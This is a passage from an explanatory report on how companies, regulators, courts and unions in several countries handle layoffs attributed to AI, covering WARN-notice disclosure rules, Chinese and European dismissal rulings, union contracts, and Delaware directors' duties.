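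In August the bank apologised and admitted that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 workers could stay in their roles, move to other ones or leave. This remedy helped the people the bank had harmed, which an executive's apology or pay cut would not have done.

Being able to check the bank's claim helped the union. Anyone answering the phones could tell whether there were fewer calls, but nobody outside Block's leadership could easily test its claim about the minimum number of people it needed. Restoring 45 jobs is also cheap for a large bank, while reversing a cut of 4,000 would have been far harder for Block.

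### What taking responsibility cost

When technology companies cut tens of thousands of jobs in late 2022 and 2023, their chief executives used similar language. In January 2023 Sundar Pichai took "full responsibility" for the decisions that led Alphabet, Google's parent company, to cut about 12,000 jobs. Marc Benioff of Salesforce took responsibility for hiring too many people. Mark Zuckerberg had made a similar statement at Meta in November 2022. All three were still running their companies two years later.

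Executives who took responsibility for layoffs also lost little pay. A few months after its layoffs, Alphabet disclosed that Pichai's pay for 2022 was about $226 million, nearly all of it in shares. The board had granted the shares before the layoffs, and Pichai kept them, though he told staff that the most senior executives would take much smaller bonuses.

When Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, cut about 1,300 jobs in February 2023, he also cut his own salary by 98 percent for the coming year and gave up his bonus. His salary was only about $300,000, and most of his wealth was in Zoom shares. Still, he is the clearest example from that period of a chief executive who gave up some of his own pay as well as making a statement about the layoffs.

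Dorsey wrote in February 2026 that he had made the decision and would "own it". He could not have followed Yuan's example, because he takes a salary of $2.75 a year and no share awards. He gains or loses through the roughly 49 million Block shares he already holds. The share price rose about $9 by the morning after the announcement, adding about $450 million to the value of his holding on paper. If he has kept the shares, they were worth about $1.6 billion more at the November price than just before the announcement, though many things affected the price over those months.

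Other senior executives at Block may also benefit. For 2026 the company planned a cash bonus that depends equally on gross profit and operating income, and a smaller payroll raises operating income.

When Pichai and Benioff took responsibility in 2023, they were admitting to an expensive mistake, which gives a board a reason to reduce a chief executive's pay. Dorsey presented his decision as foresight, which a board has reason to reward. AI washing can therefore protect an executive's pay as well as the share price.

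Some consequences have been purely reputational. Bill Winters, the chief executive of the bank Standard Chartered, apologised for remarks he had made about staff in connection with AI. He owed them that apology, but an apology does not reopen the decision about their jobs or affect an executive's pay or position.

The chief executive of WiseTech, an Australian logistics-software company that has also cut jobs because of AI, received a threat of violence. The threat is a serious harm and has nothing to do with accountability, because someone who threatens violence is not asking for an explanation. Threats also give executives a reason to say less in public, which makes it harder for workers to question them.

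### How the message changed

For a while, executives grew more willing to link job cuts to AI. Benioff, who had blamed over-hiring in 2023, later said he needed "less heads" after cutting 4,000 customer-support jobs as AI took over some of the work, Angelo reported. Andy Jassy of Amazon said in 2025 that the company would probably need a smaller workforce as AI automated tasks. Block denied in March 2025 that it was replacing people with AI, but eleven months later it gave AI as the main reason for its layoffs.

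By mid-2026 executives were talking less about smaller workforces and more about growth and speed. Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, reported in August that Dorsey was telling investors how much faster Block now shipped products, and that other businesses could copy it. Block's notice about the November layoffs referred to "better tools" for routine tasks and did not mention AI. Other US employers were still citing AI, and the number of job cuts blamed on it that month was the highest since May. The change at Block shows how easily a company can stop giving AI as a reason while still cutting similar kinds of work.

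Executives have practical reasons to worry about how staff receive news of AI job cuts. Magnus Sverke, Johnny Hellgren and Katharina Näswall pooled earlier employee surveys in *No Security* (2002) and found that people who feared for their jobs tended to trust their employers less. The surveys can't fully separate cause from effect, since people who already distrust an employer may be quicker to fear a layoff. Charlie Trevor and Anthony Nyberg found in *Keeping Your Headcount When All About You Are Losing Theirs* (2008) that companies that had laid people off later lost more of their remaining staff through resignations.

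Both studies are much older than generative AI, and workers may react differently when they think a machine could take their job next. They might be angrier, or they might stay because they expect other employers to be cutting jobs too. If Block's staff react as workers did in the older studies, some people the company wanted to keep could leave after the second round of layoffs. That would be a consequence of breaking a promise, but it would affect the company and its remaining staff well before it affected Dorsey.

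## What must companies disclose when AI replaces workers?

Dorsey decided for himself what to tell the public about Block's layoffs and whether to mention AI. US law mostly leaves that choice to executives, but it requires larger employers to warn workers and officials before a mass layoff. New York, Connecticut and California have each decided that these warnings should also cover automation.

### How a WARN notice works

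The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 (WARN) requires employers to give 60 days' written notice before a mass layoff or the closure of a site. The notice goes to the workers or their union, the state and the local government. The employer must state which jobs it will cut, where and when, and whom to contact, but it does not normally have to explain why it is cutting them.

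Some states have stricter rules. *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*, from SHRM, the main US association for human-resources staff, compares the federal and New York thresholds. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) gives the text of California's law.

| Law | Employers covered | Layoffs that require notice | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 100 or more employees | 50 at one site, if they are a third of its staff, or 500 | 60 days |
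| California | 75 or more people at the site | 50 at the site within 30 days | 60 days |
| New York | 50 or more full-time employees | 25 full-time staff, if they are a third of the site, or 250 | 90 days |

These thresholds exclude many job cuts. A company that dismisses 400 people, 40 at each of ten offices, may owe no federal notice. The 45 jobs that Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried to cut would also have been too few to require notice.

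An employer that gives no notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits under federal law, and can face a civil penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to tell the local government. California has both kinds of penalty too. An employer that dismissed 1,000 people earning $6,000 a month without warning could owe them roughly $12 million, while 60 days of the civil penalty would be $30,000. The company normally pays, since the federal act defines an employer as a "business enterprise", so a chief executive who ignored the law would be unlikely to owe the workers anything personally.

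### New York's checkbox

In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told New York's labour department to collect more information from employers that file WARN notices, according to the National Law Review. Since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it go to a second screen, where they say whether AI or another technology was the reason, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are*.

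By February 2026 more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box to cite AI, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026). They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had talked publicly about adopting AI. In December, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported that there was still no notice citing AI. But it described "the year since" a change that was by then 21 months old, so its count may not include the latest filings.

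That record is hard to reconcile with what employers say elsewhere. New York has roughly a sixteenth of US jobs, so its proportional share of the 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI from January to November 2026 would be about 9,000. Some of these would not need a notice, because the employer is small or plans to let people leave gradually, but it would be surprising if none needed one.

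One possibility is that AI has caused few large layoffs in New York. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which only 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason for their layoff, though workers may know only what their employer told them. Another is that employers leave the box blank even when AI contributed. A third is AI washing, in which companies attribute layoffs to AI when they talk to investors but omit that explanation from government forms.

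The notices alone cannot show which explanation is right, even for a single company. Andy Jassy's 2025 remark that Amazon would need a smaller workforce was a forecast, so Amazon could leave the box blank on a later notice without contradicting him.

Employers also have little reason to tick the checkbox. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes it as mandatory, but it comes from the governor's instruction, not the WARN statute. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is compulsory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". New York State Senate's *S8928* (2026), a bill introduced in January, would put a disclosure requirement into the law itself.

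According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, New York no longer requires an original signature on the notice to the state and urges employers to file through an online portal. Someone in human resources who had no part in the decision may therefore answer the question about automation.

### What Connecticut and California added

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, a broad AI law, took effect in October 2026. Giella reports that it requires WARN notices to address whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. "Connected to" could cover companies that cut staff to pay for AI as well as those that use software to do the work of the staff they cut. The law is only about two months old, so it is too early to know whether employers will answer more openly than they have in New York.

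California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, asks for much more detail. It applies when an employer already has to give notice and AI or other automated technology has caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. The employer must then state:

- how many of the layoffs are substantially due to the technology, in which occupations and at which locations;
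- which of the workers' tasks the technology will take over;
- what type of AI or other technology is responsible.

The notice must also carry the words "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top. The state will publish a summary of these notices and a quarterly count of the displacement that employers report.

Naming the tasks is the most useful of these requirements because it gives workers a specific claim to check. Commonwealth Bank's staff, for example, could check the bank's claim about calls.

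An employer still has plenty of room to decide that the law does not apply. Suppose Tolland, the invented insurer, cut its 1,000 jobs at a single site in California. The law probably does not cover the 250 jobs cut to free up cash for AI contracts, because no system replaced or automated them. A separate 250 were cut because of a forecast. The law refers to tasks that AI "will" automate, which suggests that these jobs count, but Tolland could argue that a forecast does not amount to a system replacing anyone.

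Tolland could also argue that the whole requirement does not apply, because software had taken over the work in only 200 of the 1,000 jobs and so did not cause the layoff "in substantial part". The law does not define "substantial".

The penalties are also weak. SB 951 leaves the existing penalties for failing to give notice unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. It adds no separate penalty for a notice that arrives on time but omits AI or misstates its role. The law requires a working email address and telephone number for the employer, but no executive has to sign the notice.

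Legislators removed most of the bill's stronger provisions before it passed. Earlier versions, collected in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would have required 90 days' notice and given displaced workers at companies with more than 100 staff the first chance at other jobs there. They would also have made employers notify the state when AI led them to stop hiring for a type of job. The final law only requires the state's employment department to study AI's effect on hiring and report by January 2028.

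The bill became stricter about which layoffs it covers. Thomson Reuters (2026) described a June version that covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by automation, which almost any employer could have avoided by citing a second reason.

The law's start date is uncertain. Giella gives July 2027, but the text sets no date, and GovBuddy notes that most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they are signed. SB 947, a law on automated dismissals that Newsom signed the same day, starts in July 2027, so the July date may come from confusing the two laws. Employers would be wise to prepare for January.

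### Reports from every large employer

WARN notices only cover employers that are about to make large cuts. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill, the AI Labor Information Act, that would also collect information from other companies. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would require any business operating in the state that has more than 50 employees or is publicly traded to report by 1 March each year.

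The company would estimate how many employees it had displaced, or given fewer hours, "due in full or in part" to AI. It would also estimate how many people it had hired because of AI, and how many previously filled jobs it had decided not to fill. The state would publish totals by industry, region and company size. A company that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $500 a day. If it corrected the failure within 90 days, the state would have to reduce or waive the penalty.

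Senator Michelle Hinchey, the bill's sponsor, originally wanted to tax companies that displaced workers with AI. The National Law Review reported that she dropped the tax because she had no good answer about where the money would go. In early September, *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) described efforts to persuade Hochul, who had not yet signed the bill. She has until the end of the year to decide.

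Congress is considering a similar measure. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. The bill would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, which would publish the results. It had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

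### What large companies say voluntarily

Companies could voluntarily acknowledge in their public documents that AI may put people out of work, but very few do. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the MIT FutureTech research group, examined 200 of the world's largest listed companies. The sample comprised the 100 largest by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900.

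The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. They used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of 24 risks from AI, and people then checked every classification. The companies could correct errors or send missing documents, but only 16 responded.

Only 3 percent of the 100 largest companies acknowledged inequality and unemployment as a risk of AI, while 41 percent acknowledged discrimination. The estimate for the largest 1,000 companies was also 3 percent, which implies that three companies in the random sample mentioned inequality and unemployment.

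Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data. The bank has an interest in the subject because it tried to replace staff with a voice bot, but the finding that large companies rarely mention unemployment does not obviously favour the bank.

The other 97 companies behind the 3 percent figure have not necessarily ignored the problem, because a company can plan carefully for displaced workers without publishing anything. A company can also tell investors that AI will let it operate with fewer people, but the study would not necessarily count that as acknowledging a risk, since shareholders may see a smaller payroll as a benefit. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers because they were not publicly listed.

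### Would more disclosure help?

Supporters of mandatory reporting say governments need better evidence before they can help displaced workers. Hinchey and the unions backing her make this argument in the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), saying the data would show where retraining is needed. Annual reports would also allow comparisons over time, which occasional press releases do not.

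Disclosure may also change how companies behave. Saeri and colleagues cite research on a British rule that made listed companies publish their greenhouse-gas emissions. Those companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to similar European ones. But a company can measure the fuel it burns, whereas it has to estimate how many jobs AI has displaced. If reported displacement fell after a disclosure law, employers might have kept more staff, or they might have started giving other reasons for job cuts.

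Employers object that they cannot produce a reliable estimate. *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, by The Business Council of New York State, the state's main business lobby, calls it "operationally impossible" to separate AI from restructuring and wider economic conditions. This is partly right, because the number depends on what is counted, even with full records. Software took over 200 of Tolland's jobs, but 80 of those would have gone anyway. The number lost to AI could reasonably be put at 120, at 370 if jobs cut on a forecast are included, or at 620 if those cut to pay for AI are also included. The words "in part" could also cover almost any decision at a company that uses AI every day.

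But some companies do link job cuts to AI when they choose to. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that adopting AI had reduced its workforce, according to the National Law Review. A company that can say this in a financial filing can give the state a rough estimate of the jobs lost to AI and explain its method. The labour department could make these estimates more comparable by asking every employer how many of the jobs it cut it would have kept if it had not used AI.

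David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and criticised the New York bill for not distinguishing between the two. But if AI helps three people do work that used to take ten, and the company dismisses the other seven, AI has displaced those seven even though no tool does anyone's whole job. Companies would count them correctly if they reported which jobs they would have kept without AI.

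The Business Council also worries about penalties, trade secrets and the labour department's power to add further requirements. The 90-day grace period makes the penalties fairly mild. Publishing only totals protects most business secrets, though a total for a small industry in one region could still reveal what its largest employer is doing. The concern about further requirements is reasonable, because the bill sets few limits on what the department could add. The Council also says federal law will probably soon replace any state rule, but Congress has not yet passed such a law, and New York would have no data while it waited.

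A more serious problem is that disclosure can harm employers who are honest. *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (Onwards HR, 2025) quotes Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that sells layoff-management software, warning of "real reputational risk" in blaming AI for layoffs. No employer has yet ticked New York's box, so the first to do so could expect headlines, while leaving it blank attracts no attention. Investors, however, can reward companies for attributing layoffs to AI, as Block's share price suggests.

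Companies would have less reason to play down AI's role in job losses if every large employer reported annually, since none would stand out simply for answering. Publishing only combined totals would reduce that incentive further. Legislators would still learn more about the labour market, but they could not question any particular executive, and the public could not see which companies had displaced workers. California's notices are better suited to holding a company to account, but they give it more reason to play down AI's role.

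Mandatory reports would still miss much of the slowdown in hiring young workers that the payroll data show. New York's annual report would count existing jobs that a company decided not to refill, but not new jobs it decided not to create. If a growing firm used AI instead of creating 50 junior jobs, it could truthfully report that it had left no existing job unfilled.

All these rules rely on employers to report their own conduct. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, suggested to the National Law Review that New York work with AI developers to get more timely data on how businesses use their models. Such data could show which tasks companies are automating, but a developer does not know whether its customer then dismissed anyone.

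A simpler improvement would be requiring a senior executive to sign the answer and penalising statements the executive knew were false. Chief executives of US-listed companies already have to certify their annual financial reports. The state could also ask any employer that publicly credits AI but omits it from its WARN notice to explain the difference, for which there might be a good reason.

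## Can workers contest or bargain over replacement by AI?

Whether workers can challenge a decision to cut their jobs, or bargain over it beforehand, depends largely on what their employer has to justify. A notice that only explains the decision doesn't give them a way to save their jobs. US employers usually don't have to justify the decision at all. Chinese employers need a legal ground for the dismissal, and Japanese employers need to show that they had to cut jobs and tried alternatives. German and French employers have to discuss their plans with elected staff representatives before they act.

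### Employment at will

Most US employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. An employer still cannot dismiss someone for their race, sex or age, or for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, and some workers have contracts that give them more protection. Montana is the only state that generally requires employers to have a good reason for dismissing someone after a probation period. But a clerk who loses a job to software usually has no legal claim, even if the software turns out not to work.

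No worker could make Dorsey prove that AI would do the work of 4,000 people, which helps explain how he could decide on Block's cuts so quickly.

Unions can demand more, though only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to one. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a company had to bargain with the union before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), it held that a company closing part of its business for economic reasons had to bargain over the effects, such as severance, but not over the decision to close. An employer that hands the same work to software looks more like the company in *Fibreboard*, but one that reorganises its whole business around AI could argue it is closer to *First National Maintenance*.

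### Chinese rulings on AI dismissals

In China an employer needs a legally recognised ground to dismiss a worker. Companies replacing workers with AI have relied on Article 40(3) of the Labor Contract Law (translation published by China Justice Observer, 2012). It applies when the "objective conditions" behind a contract have changed so much that the parties cannot carry it out, and they have tried and failed to agree on new terms. The worker gets a month's notice or a month's pay instead, plus severance of one month's pay for each year of service. If the dismissal is unlawful, the worker can demand the job back or take double severance.

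A worker surnamed Liu had collected map data by hand for a Beijing technology company since 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection using AI and abolished his department. It dismissed him that December under Article 40(3). An arbitration panel ruled for Liu and two courts upheld the panel's ruling, according to L&E Global's *China* (2026). Beijing's labour bureau publicised the case on 26 December 2025.

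The panel reasoned that a change in "objective conditions" must be unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control, like a natural disaster or a change in the law that forces a company to relocate. Adopting AI is a choice companies make to compete, and new technology is an ordinary business risk the company was trying to pass on to Liu. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the company also failed to prove it had discussed changing his contract before dismissing him.

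Leodex's *Beijing rules AI automation cannot justify mass layoffs, orders compensation* puts Liu's compensation at 791,815 yuan. Leodex is an obscure source, but the figure is plausible. Double severance for his length of service is 31 months' pay, so the figure would imply a salary of about 25,500 yuan a month.

In Hangzhou, a worker surnamed Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the answers of AI models. When AI took over his work, his employer offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled in his favour and publicised the case in April 2026. It found that adopting AI was not the kind of change Article 40(3) covers, and that a job with a 40 percent pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

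Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* reports an award of more than 260,000 yuan. The company had offered 311,695 yuan when it dismissed the worker, Zhou, according to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). The award was probably on top of that offer, since Zhou had gone to arbitration seeking more and the award alone would have been less.

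The law was less settled than these two cases suggest. *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (许, 2026) reports that an arbitration panel in Guangzhou rejected a claim by a graphic designer surnamed Wei, which two courts later accepted. His employer had abolished his job but still needed designers for complex projects. It claimed to have offered him one of those jobs but could not prove it, and Wei said he would have accepted. The courts ordered the company to pay him about 35,000 yuan on top of the 41,000 it had already paid.

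Chen Shiyuan, the judge in Wei's case, said that whether AI can justify a dismissal depends on whether its takeover of a particular job in a particular industry is irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control, according to 央广网's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026). A company whose entire industry had suddenly automated might therefore win.

Employers can fairly object that nobody foresaw modern AI when they signed many of these contracts. Qi Bin, a Shanghai lawyer, makes this point in *Beijing Labor Arbitration Case Declares AI-Driven Layoffs to Be Illegal* (Zhang, 2025). In 2009 neither Liu nor his employer could have known that AI would collect map data. But the company could expect some technology to change the work eventually, and it decided when to switch and kept the savings. Those are good reasons for it to bear more of the cost than Liu.

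The rulings also leave a large gap, because a company may find it easier to replace 30 people with AI than to replace one. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) reports that Chinese judges have held that replacing workers with AI does not justify mass layoffs. But Article 41 of the same law explicitly allows an employer to lay off 20 or more people, or at least a tenth of its workforce, after a major technological innovation. The employer must first try changing contracts. It must then explain the situation to the union or all the staff 30 days ahead, listen to their views and report its plan to the labour authorities.

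Even a worker who wins may not get much. In China, lawful severance for someone with four years' service would be four months' pay, or about 17 weeks. A company that broke the law and lost in court would owe double, or about 35 weeks. That is about 11 weeks more than the 24 weeks Block voluntarily gave such a worker in February, ignoring China's cap for high earners.

Many workers never get as far as a court ruling. Eli Friedman, a labour scholar at Cornell, told Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) that the Chinese state lacks the capacity or the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. He noted that Zhou is 35, which many Chinese technology companies consider too old. The government wants companies to adopt AI quickly, so it could change its position if the rulings slowed adoption.

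### Necessity and alternatives in Japan

Japanese courts look more closely at whether the employer needed to cut jobs at all. They also generally consider whether it tried to avoid dismissals, chose fairly whom to dismiss, and explained its plans and consulted staff. If a court rejects the dismissal, the worker is still an employee and can claim back pay.

An executive who dismissed people because of a forecast about AI would struggle to show that the dismissals were necessary, especially if the company's profits were growing as quickly as Block's. But the company need not be close to bankruptcy, and courts have disagreed about whether it must meet all four requirements.

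Under Japanese law, an employer's effort to avoid dismissals can include moving people to other jobs, asking for volunteers to leave and freezing recruitment. The law therefore gives employers a reason to protect existing staff at the expense of people looking for work.

### How German works councils bargain

German judges rarely question a company's decision to automate. They check that the decision is not arbitrary, that the job has really gone and that the employer has no other suitable vacancy. They also check that the employer chose fairly among comparable staff, taking account of age, length of service, dependants and disability.

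Workers have more influence earlier, through the works council, a body that staff at a workplace can elect whether or not they belong to a union. When a company with more than 20 employees plans a major change, such as replacing a large part of its staff with AI, it has to go through four steps with the council:

1. **Information.** Management tells the council about the plan while there is still time to change it. The council can bring in an expert at the company's expense to assess the AI.
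2. **Consultation.** The two sides discuss how the plan would affect staff, and the council can suggest alternatives such as retraining or shorter hours.
3. **Reconciliation of interests.** They try to agree on whether, when and how the change will happen. If they fail, they can go to a conciliation board with a neutral chair, but the board cannot impose an agreement. A company that skips this step may owe compensation to the people it dismisses.
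4. **Compensation plan.** They negotiate what affected workers will receive. Here the board can usually impose a settlement if they cannot agree.

The compensation plan often starts from half a month's pay for each year of service, so someone earning €4,000 a month would receive €20,000 after ten years. The board generally cannot impose a plan if the company is less than four years old, or if the cuts are smaller and involve only dismissals.

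The works council can delay job cuts and make them more expensive, but it cannot veto them. Management does need its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which includes many AI tools but not all. One works council tried to stop staff using ChatGPT through their own accounts, but a Hamburg court ruled against it in 2024 because the employer could not see what staff did there.

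On Bovens's definition, the works council is a real forum, and unlike a court it can question managers before anyone has lost a job.

### French courts and suspended AI tools

Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal* exaggerates the difference between France and China. It presents them as opposites because French law lists technological change among the valid grounds for dismissal. But China also permits large-scale layoffs for technological reasons, and French employers must try to retrain workers and find them other jobs before dismissing them.

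French workers have had more success challenging how companies introduce AI. A company with at least 50 employees must consult its social and economic committee, an elected staff body, before introducing new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre heard the case of an employer that had started using AI tools before its committee had given an opinion. The employer argued that it was only testing them, but some had been in use for several months, which the court considered more than an experiment. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation ended, according to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025).

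In July 2025 a court in Créteil suspended generative AI tools at a publishing group that had not consulted its staff. The journalists' union SNJ identified the companies as the trade magazine publishers Groupe Moniteur and Gisi in *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*. The threat of a ruling can be enough to stop a company temporarily, as when the software company CS Group France paused two new programs while it waited for a decision, according to the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026).

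In February 2026 a Paris court held that Microsoft's Copilot 365 assistant was not a significant enough project to require consultation, as CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* explains. This is a problem for French workers, because a company can introduce a general assistant as a minor aid and only later discover that it needs fewer people. Even where the employer must consult the committee, it can reject the committee's opinion. The suspensions give workers time and information, but do not permanently protect their jobs.

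### Rules that require a human decision

EU law requires employers to consult staff representatives before mass layoffs, whatever the cause. Newer proposals deal mainly with software that manages people. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management that would require a human to make decisions such as hiring and dismissal. The Commission's 2026 programme scheduled a Quality Jobs Act, which could include such rules, for the end of the year. A directive on platform work, which governments had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, already requires a human to decide whether to terminate the account of someone such as a delivery rider.

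California has taken a similar approach to employees. SB 947, which Newsom signed on the same day as the state's new disclosure law, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision using other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) adds that the bill required notices to workers and gave them access to data. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) overstates the law by describing it as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. An employer can still rely mainly on AI if a person checks the result.

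Suppose Tolland, the invented insurer, uses software to rank its 800 claims handlers and wants to dismiss the 200 with the lowest scores. If managers simply accept the ranking, they are relying solely on the software. They would need to check it against something else, such as supervisors' reviews.

But if the chief executive decides that AI can do the work of 200 handlers, and managers themselves choose which 200 to dismiss, SB 947 does not apply because no automated system has made the decision. The law limits the use of AI to choose whom to dismiss, but it leaves executives free to replace people with AI.

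SB 928, which Newsom also signed in September, goes further for one group of public employees by prohibiting California State University from replacing faculty with AI, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). Extending that rule to private companies would be a much bigger step, because they would have to keep paying workers while competitors elsewhere automated.

### Agreements that limit automation

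Some unions have negotiated limits that the law does not provide. The Writers Guild of America, which represents US screenwriters, won its first rules on generative AI after a 148-day strike in 2023. Under the agreement, AI could not count as a writer, and studios could not use material it produced to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios also could not make writers use AI, and had to tell writers if any material they gave them was AI-generated. These terms protected writers' pay and credit on each project, but a studio could still commission fewer scripts.

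Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts negotiated protection for their jobs. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, went on strike for three days in October 2024 and ratified a new contract in February 2025. The contract runs until September 2030 and bars port operators from introducing fully automated equipment. Operators can add semi-automated cranes, but reportedly have to add a worker for each one.

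Under an agreement that video-game performers ratified in July 2025, companies must obtain a performer's consent before creating a digital replica and disclose how they will use it. Performers can suspend their consent during a strike, so that companies cannot use replicas to replace them.

Other agreements focus on notice and money. The Culinary Union's 2023 contracts with Las Vegas casinos promised workers $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminated their jobs. The contract for Politico's journalists required 60 days' notice before the company introduced AI that would significantly affect their work. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract's AI rules, so these promises can be enforceable.

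Dockworkers could win a ban because a strike closes ports and quickly costs many other businesses money. Most office workers have far less leverage, and may have even less if AI can do their jobs during a strike. They can still win smaller disputes through a union, as the Finance Sector Union did over 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank, but few US office workers have one.

### Does protection discourage hiring?

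The main objection to strict dismissal law is that it makes employers reluctant to hire people they may not be able to dismiss. In *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (2006), David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab studied US states whose courts had made exceptions to at-will employment. One exception, which let workers hold employers to implied promises of job security, reduced employment by 0.8 to 1.7 percent. The researchers found no similarly clear effect from the other exceptions.

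That is a modest effect, but across the United States it would mean 1.3 to 2.7 million fewer jobs, many times the number of cuts employers have attributed to AI this year. The comparison is rough, since employers' announcements are incomplete and dismissal law also protects people from losing their jobs for other reasons. But it suggests that a general restriction on dismissals, if used only to deal with AI, would eliminate a lot of jobs relative to the number it protected.

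Strict dismissal rules may also encourage automation. Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler found in *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007) that after states adopted wrongful-discharge protections, factories used more capital per worker. An employer that expects trouble dismissing a new clerk has another reason to buy software instead.

These studies are stronger evidence against making dismissals difficult in general than against requiring companies to consult their staff. A German employer can still automate if it negotiates first and pays compensation, and it knows the procedure in advance. A US employer facing a lawsuit over an implied promise is much less able to predict what the dismissal will cost. But consultation also has costs, and an employer can avoid both the talks and the compensation by not replacing people who leave.

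Dismissal law also cannot help people whom employers never hire, who account for most of the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers. Works councils and unions mostly represent people who already have jobs, so they may not help much either.

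## To whom do executives answer under company law?

Company law rarely gives displaced workers another way to challenge an executive. Directors and officers owe their duties to the company. Shareholders sometimes sue them for failing in those duties, but in most countries neither the company's staff nor their union can enforce them.

### Why dismissed workers can rarely sue

Most large US companies are registered in Delaware, so Delaware law governs the duties of their directors and officers. The two main fiduciary duties are care and loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before making a decision. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit and not their own.

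If a director breaks one of these duties, the law treats the company as the victim. Boards seldom sue their own members, so a shareholder can bring a claim, called a derivative action, on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. A dismissed worker who owns shares could try this, but would have to argue that the dismissals hurt the company, and winning would not restore the worker's job.

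Delaware law expects directors to increase the company's long-term value to shareholders, but largely lets them decide how. It does not oblige a company to cut any job that a machine can do more cheaply, although executives' defenders sometimes say it does. A board that retrained its claims handlers because it expected to need them later would be as safe from a lawsuit as one that dismissed them. It would get into legal trouble only if it openly stopped trying to benefit shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at the classified-advertising company Craigslist, partly because the people controlling the company had said they were not trying to maximise its value.

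### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors made a decision challenged by shareholders in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that it would help the company. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a case about a health-care company, the Delaware judge Allen (1996) explained that directors are not liable even for a decision that a judge considers "stupid" or "egregious", as long as they reached it rationally or were trying in good faith to help the company.

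Allen argued that judges and juries are poorly equipped to second-guess business decisions, and that shareholders who want better judgement should elect better directors. The first argument holds up well for AI, since a judge is unlikely to forecast its abilities better than a board. The second is weak for a company like Block, where directors and executive officers hold more than half the votes.

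Suppose Tolland, the invented insurer, is a Delaware company, and the software that it expected to take over 250 jobs never works. Claims pile up and the company loses $40 million. A shareholder who wants to sue the chief executive on Tolland's behalf has to do four things:

1. Own shares from the time of the decision until the end of the case.
2. Ask the board to sue her, or show in detail that at least half the directors could not consider such a request impartially.
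3. Show that she was disloyal, acted in bad faith or was grossly negligent, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness.
4. Show that her conduct caused the loss.

The claim would probably fail at the second or third step, because she made an honest forecast that turned out to be wrong. It would be much stronger if she had seen tests in which the software failed and hidden them from the board. Even then, the $40 million would go to Tolland and the 250 workers would get nothing.

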